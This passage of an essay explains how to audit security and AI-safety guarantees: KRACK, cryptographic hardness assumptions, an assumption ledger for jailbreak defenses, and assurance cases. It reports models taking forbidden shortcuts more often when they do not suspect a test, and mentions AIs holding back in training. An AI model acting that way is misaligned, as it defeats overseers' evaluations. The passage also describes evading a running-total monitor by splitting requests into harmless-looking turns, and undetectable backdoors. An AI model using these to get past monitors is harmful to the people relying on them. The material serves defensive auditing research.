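Two components can also each have a correct security proof that doesn't cover their combination. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had separately proved this handshake and the encryption method secure. But in 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack called KRACK (key reinstallation attack) that affected most devices with Wi-Fi.

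The encryption combines each packet of data with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the packet's number:

> encrypted packet = packet ⊕ stream(key, packet number)

Here ⊕ combines the two bit by bit. A device must never use the same number twice with the same key, because both packets would then use the same stream. Anyone who knew the contents of one packet could work out the stream and read the other.

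Messages sometimes get lost, so an access point resends the third message of the handshake if it receives no reply. Many devices responded to the second copy by reinstalling the same key, which also reset their packet numbers. An attacker could cause this by blocking the reply.

The handshake proof showed that the key stays secret and that an attacker cannot impersonate either side. Both remained true during the attack. But the proof did not model when a device installs the key, so it did not rule out installing it twice. The encryption method was secure only if packet numbers never repeated.

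An auditor could have noticed the problem without finding a mistake in the mathematics. Vanhoef discovered it while reading one operating system's code, when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. Radio noise can also cause a key to be reinstalled, without any attacker, by destroying the last message of the handshake, so records of ordinary traffic might have shown that packet numbers sometimes repeated.

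The official fix did not fully solve the problem. A follow-up paper, *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018), showed that an attacker could still make devices reinstall a key shared by the whole network. It concluded that preventing such attacks was harder than expected and recommended a formal model of the standard. Other researchers later built one in which attackers can exploit repeated packet numbers. The model reproduces the attack if the countermeasures are left out, and the researchers proved that the key stays secret with certain countermeasures in place.

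In the privacy libraries, the distributed systems and the Wi-Fi standard, the faults were mostly where a proved component met something outside the proof, so auditors should probably start there. This pattern may partly reflect where the researchers looked. Fonseca and colleagues, for instance, concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, and accept that they may have missed bugs in the operating system or the core of the verifier.

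### Assumptions about hard problems

Many cryptographic proofs depend on an assumption that nobody has proved, namely that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. The theorem then has this form:

> if someone can break the system efficiently, they can also solve the problem efficiently

If someone finds a fast way to solve the problem, the theorem is still true, but it no longer protects anyone.

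In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each had independently found flaws in part of the internet's cryptography through tests of unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics and are not new. The companies don't name the algorithms, but they say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

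Cryptographers test such assumptions by trying to break them, and they trust an algorithm more the longer it survives. They also attack deliberately weakened versions to see how much safety margin is left. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an AI-assisted attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. Another attack significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Neither result affected any system in use.

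Years of failed attacks are strong evidence of security only against attackers like those who tried. When a more capable attacker appears, as AI models have in cryptography, some of that evidence loses its value. The same applies to any AI defense trusted mainly because nobody has broken it yet.

An organization can keep a list of which systems depend on which algorithms, so that it knows what to replace if a mathematical discovery breaks one. Attackers can also rely on hardness assumptions. The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable depend on cryptography, so a weakness in the signature scheme that hides a backdoor could make that backdoor easier to find.

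### A procedure for AI defenses

Cryptographers usually state their assumptions explicitly. The inventors of AI defenses often don't, so an auditor may first have to work out what a defense assumes. In the August 2026 audit of six jailbreak defenses, Pratap and colleagues followed four steps:

1. **Extract the assumption.** If the defense has a theorem, they took its stated condition. Otherwise they inferred a condition from the inventors' explanation of why the defense works.
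2. **Ask whether the attack can satisfy it.** This takes reasoning about the form of the attack, not an experiment.
3. **Predict the measurable sign of failure.** They wrote down what the results should look like if the assumption were false.
4. **Measure.** They ran the defense and compared the results with the prediction.

The result is an assumption ledger, which lists each defense's assumptions and the evidence that would show each one to be false. Pratap and colleagues fixed their predictions before looking at the results, so they couldn't adjust the predictions afterward.

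One entry concerns a monitor that watches a conversation and stops it if the user seems to be working toward something harmful. The monitor gives each turn a score and keeps a running total:

> new total = max(0, old total + score for this turn)

The detector raises an alarm when the total score reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 3, the alarm sounds after about three harmful turns if they score +1 on average, but the total seldom gets that far if they score around zero. This rule provably detects a change about as quickly as any rule can for a given rate of false alarms, provided that scores average below zero in harmless conversations and above zero once an attack begins.

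| Step | Entry for the monitor |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Harmful turns raise the total on average |
| Can the attack satisfy it? | Not if the attacker splits a request into turns that each look harmless |
| Predicted sign | Alarms are about as rare in successful attacks as in other conversations |
| Measurement | Alarms in 12% of successful attacks and 15% of other conversations |

The measurement closely matches the prediction. But the monitor's inventors did not specify how to add up the scores, so Pratap and colleagues chose this rule themselves. The entry shows that their version of the monitor failed, but the original might not have.

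Fixing a prediction in advance helps only if some result would contradict it. Another defense hides parts of a prompt and has the model fill them in. The prediction in the ledger was that the results would follow the model's own behavior and that the final vote would amplify noise. But the defense cut the success rate of attacks on one model from 56% to 28%, a difference too large to explain by chance. Pratap and colleagues still treat this as confirmation because they attribute the change to noise. A prediction that fits both no effect and a large effect isn't a useful test, so each ledger entry should also state which result would count in the defense's favor.

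An audit should also include an attack that satisfies the assumption, and this audit had none. If a defense stops such an attack but not the others, the false assumption is a good explanation for the difference. If it stops none of the attacks, the auditor may have set up the defense wrongly.

For people who want to use a defense, Pratap and colleagues recommend a shorter audit. It begins with writing down the assumption and checking whether the defense could certify anything at all. Suppose a defense takes a vote among N altered copies of a prompt, and an operator wants to show with the usual 95% confidence interval that most such copies are safe. Even if all N copies turn out safe, the lower end of the interval is only:

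> 0.025^(1/N)

This is 0.48 for five copies and 0.54 for six. A majority requires more than 0.5, so the operator can tell without running the model that a defense using five copies can't certify any prompt at this level of confidence.

The operator should then measure whether the defense makes any model less safe, and try at least one attack spread over several turns. One model in the audit, DeepSeek-r1, refused all 100 single prompts, but 75.7% of the attacks spread over four turns succeeded against it. Such an audit can show that a defense is inadequate, but a defense that passes may still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

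### What developers should publish

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues recommend changes to how researchers test and present certificates:

- **Test on realistic data.** Results on standard image collections may not carry over to the data a user has. Researchers should also explain what a radius means for that data. A radius of 2 might contain every image in one collection and only a single image in another.
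- **Match the attacker's measure of distance.** Certificates should cover the kinds of change that attackers are likely to make, which may require combining several certificates or inventing new ones.
- **Report the costs in a comparable way.** Users need to know how much time and memory a method takes and how easily they can spread the work over many machines. The annual verification competition does this for some methods but leaves out randomized smoothing.
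- **Publish code that others can audit.** They point to OpenDP, an open-source privacy project whose contributors check both the code and the proofs.
- **State the limits plainly.** Researchers should describe a certificate as a limited assurance for a particular threat model, not as general protection.

They also want operators to use a certificate as one part of a continuing risk assessment, alongside human reviewers and other checks. In their view, an operator can currently learn something reliable about a particular input only when the certificate is missing. That claim is too strong in the rare cases where the operator knows how much an attacker could have changed the input.

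OpenDP is a sensible example to follow. Cebere and colleagues consider its components well tested, and cite it as a reason their simplest audit can assume that the basic building blocks are correct. But someone still has to check open-source code, since all the libraries in which they found violations were open source.

An assurance case shows how the separate assumptions in a ledger combine to support a conclusion. Engineers use assurance cases for aircraft, medical devices and other systems that could do serious harm. The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues is an example for AI. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on safety-critical software, argue that an assurance case should also record reasons for doubt, which they call defeaters. For example, a claim might be false, or the evidence might not support it. The developers must then answer each defeater or openly accept the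 remaining risk.

In the debate case, for example, a defeater for the claim that training is complete is that an AI holding back could look the same as a fully trained one. Recording this doubt doesn't resolve it, but reviewers can see that the claim is still open. If the case contained only supporting evidence, they would have to think of the objection themselves.

### A check for each class of assumption

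The table applies published checks to the five classes of assumption behind a guarantee. Each class has one row for an existing defense or training method and one for a proposed guarantee of alignment.

| Assumption about | Guarantee | Published check | What the check cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property | Certified image classifier | Ask people to label altered images from the certified region | That the label is right for images nobody looked at |
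| The property | Guaranteed safe AI | Break the system on purpose and see whether the proof still passes | That the specification covers harms nobody thought of |
| The attacker | Jailbreak defense | Follow the four-step audit | That the defense would survive an attack designed for it |
| The attacker | Debate | Compare the judge's verdicts with known answers throughout training | That a more capable AI would not find another way to fool the judge |
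| The computation | Certified image classifier | Search certified regions for counterexamples in the running program | That none exist, there or on another machine |
| The computation | Guaranteed safe AI | Have expert testers attack the finished machine | That it would survive attacks they didn't try |
| The tool | Neural network verifier | Plant counterexamples and see whether the verifier misses them | That it handles other types of network correctly |
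| The tool | Debate | Check the theorem in Lean | That the theorem's premises hold in practice |
| The origin | Krum, for shared training | Measure during training whether the theorem's condition holds | That it holds when nobody knows which workers are honest |
| The origin | Debate | Look for signs that training has leveled off | That the AI was not holding back |

Some of these checks come from other fields. Fonseca and colleagues deliberately broke ordinary software rather than an AI system, and the testers who attacked a verified helicopter were testing conventional code. Both methods should work for AI that controls a well-understood machine. How to use them is less clear when the specification concerns advice or social harm, because auditors might disagree about whether a deliberately altered system is worse.

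Lean can confirm what it tests, unless it has a bug. The other checks can show that an assumption is false but not that it is true. A clean result is stronger evidence if the check has already found faults in similar systems, because auditors then know it can detect them.

### Future conditions and hidden faults

Some assumptions concern events after release, so an audit before release can't establish them. For example, a certificate may require that nobody changes the order in which a computer adds numbers, and CaMeL's protection may require that nobody connects a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers. Operators can monitor for signs of such changes and decide in advance who will respond.

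Monitoring works only if signs of a false assumption appear early enough to respond. The weaknesses in internet cryptography existed for as long as people had used the algorithms. Even after discovering them, Anthropic and OpenAI need months to replace their systems. Until an organization finishes replacing its systems, it has to rely on attackers not knowing the attack method. If an AI controls something dangerous, the first sign of a false assumption could be an accident.

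Other faults, such as the undetectable backdoors described earlier, can escape every efficient test of the finished model. To guard against these, the customer has to control or verify the training.

### Systems that suspect a test

An audit of an AI's behavior also assumes that the AI behaves the same way in tests as in use, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses results that Anthropic published in November 2026 for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and a judge scored how much the model's awareness of being tested affected its behavior. This awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the conversations, up from 36% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

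The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might take a harmful action because it assumes nothing is real. Outsiders can't correct the test results for this effect without knowing its direction and size.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt models to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a behavioral benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with added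 protections against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The post reporting the experiment calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single artificial task.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of the runs. The tester then measures:

> measured rate = s × rate when suspicious + (1 − s) × rate when not suspicious

If the rate were 7% when the model was suspicious and 34% when it was not, and the model was suspicious in 90% of the test runs, the tester would measure about 10%. If the model were never suspicious in use, the rate there would be 34%, more than three times as high. Running more tests would make the 10% estimate more precise but no closer to 34%.

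Developers can run the same task with and without a statement that it is a test, and record any difference in the ledger as a sign that the assumption is false. Finding no difference would be weak evidence that the assumption is true, because the model might suspect a test either way. For the same reason, the 34% in the experiment could be lower than the rate in real use.

Measurements of how often a trained AI exploits its judge can be misleading, because the AI may act differently if it detects that it is being tested. Checking a debate theorem in Lean or searching for rounding errors in a fixed classifier avoids this problem, since neither result depends on whether a model detects a test.
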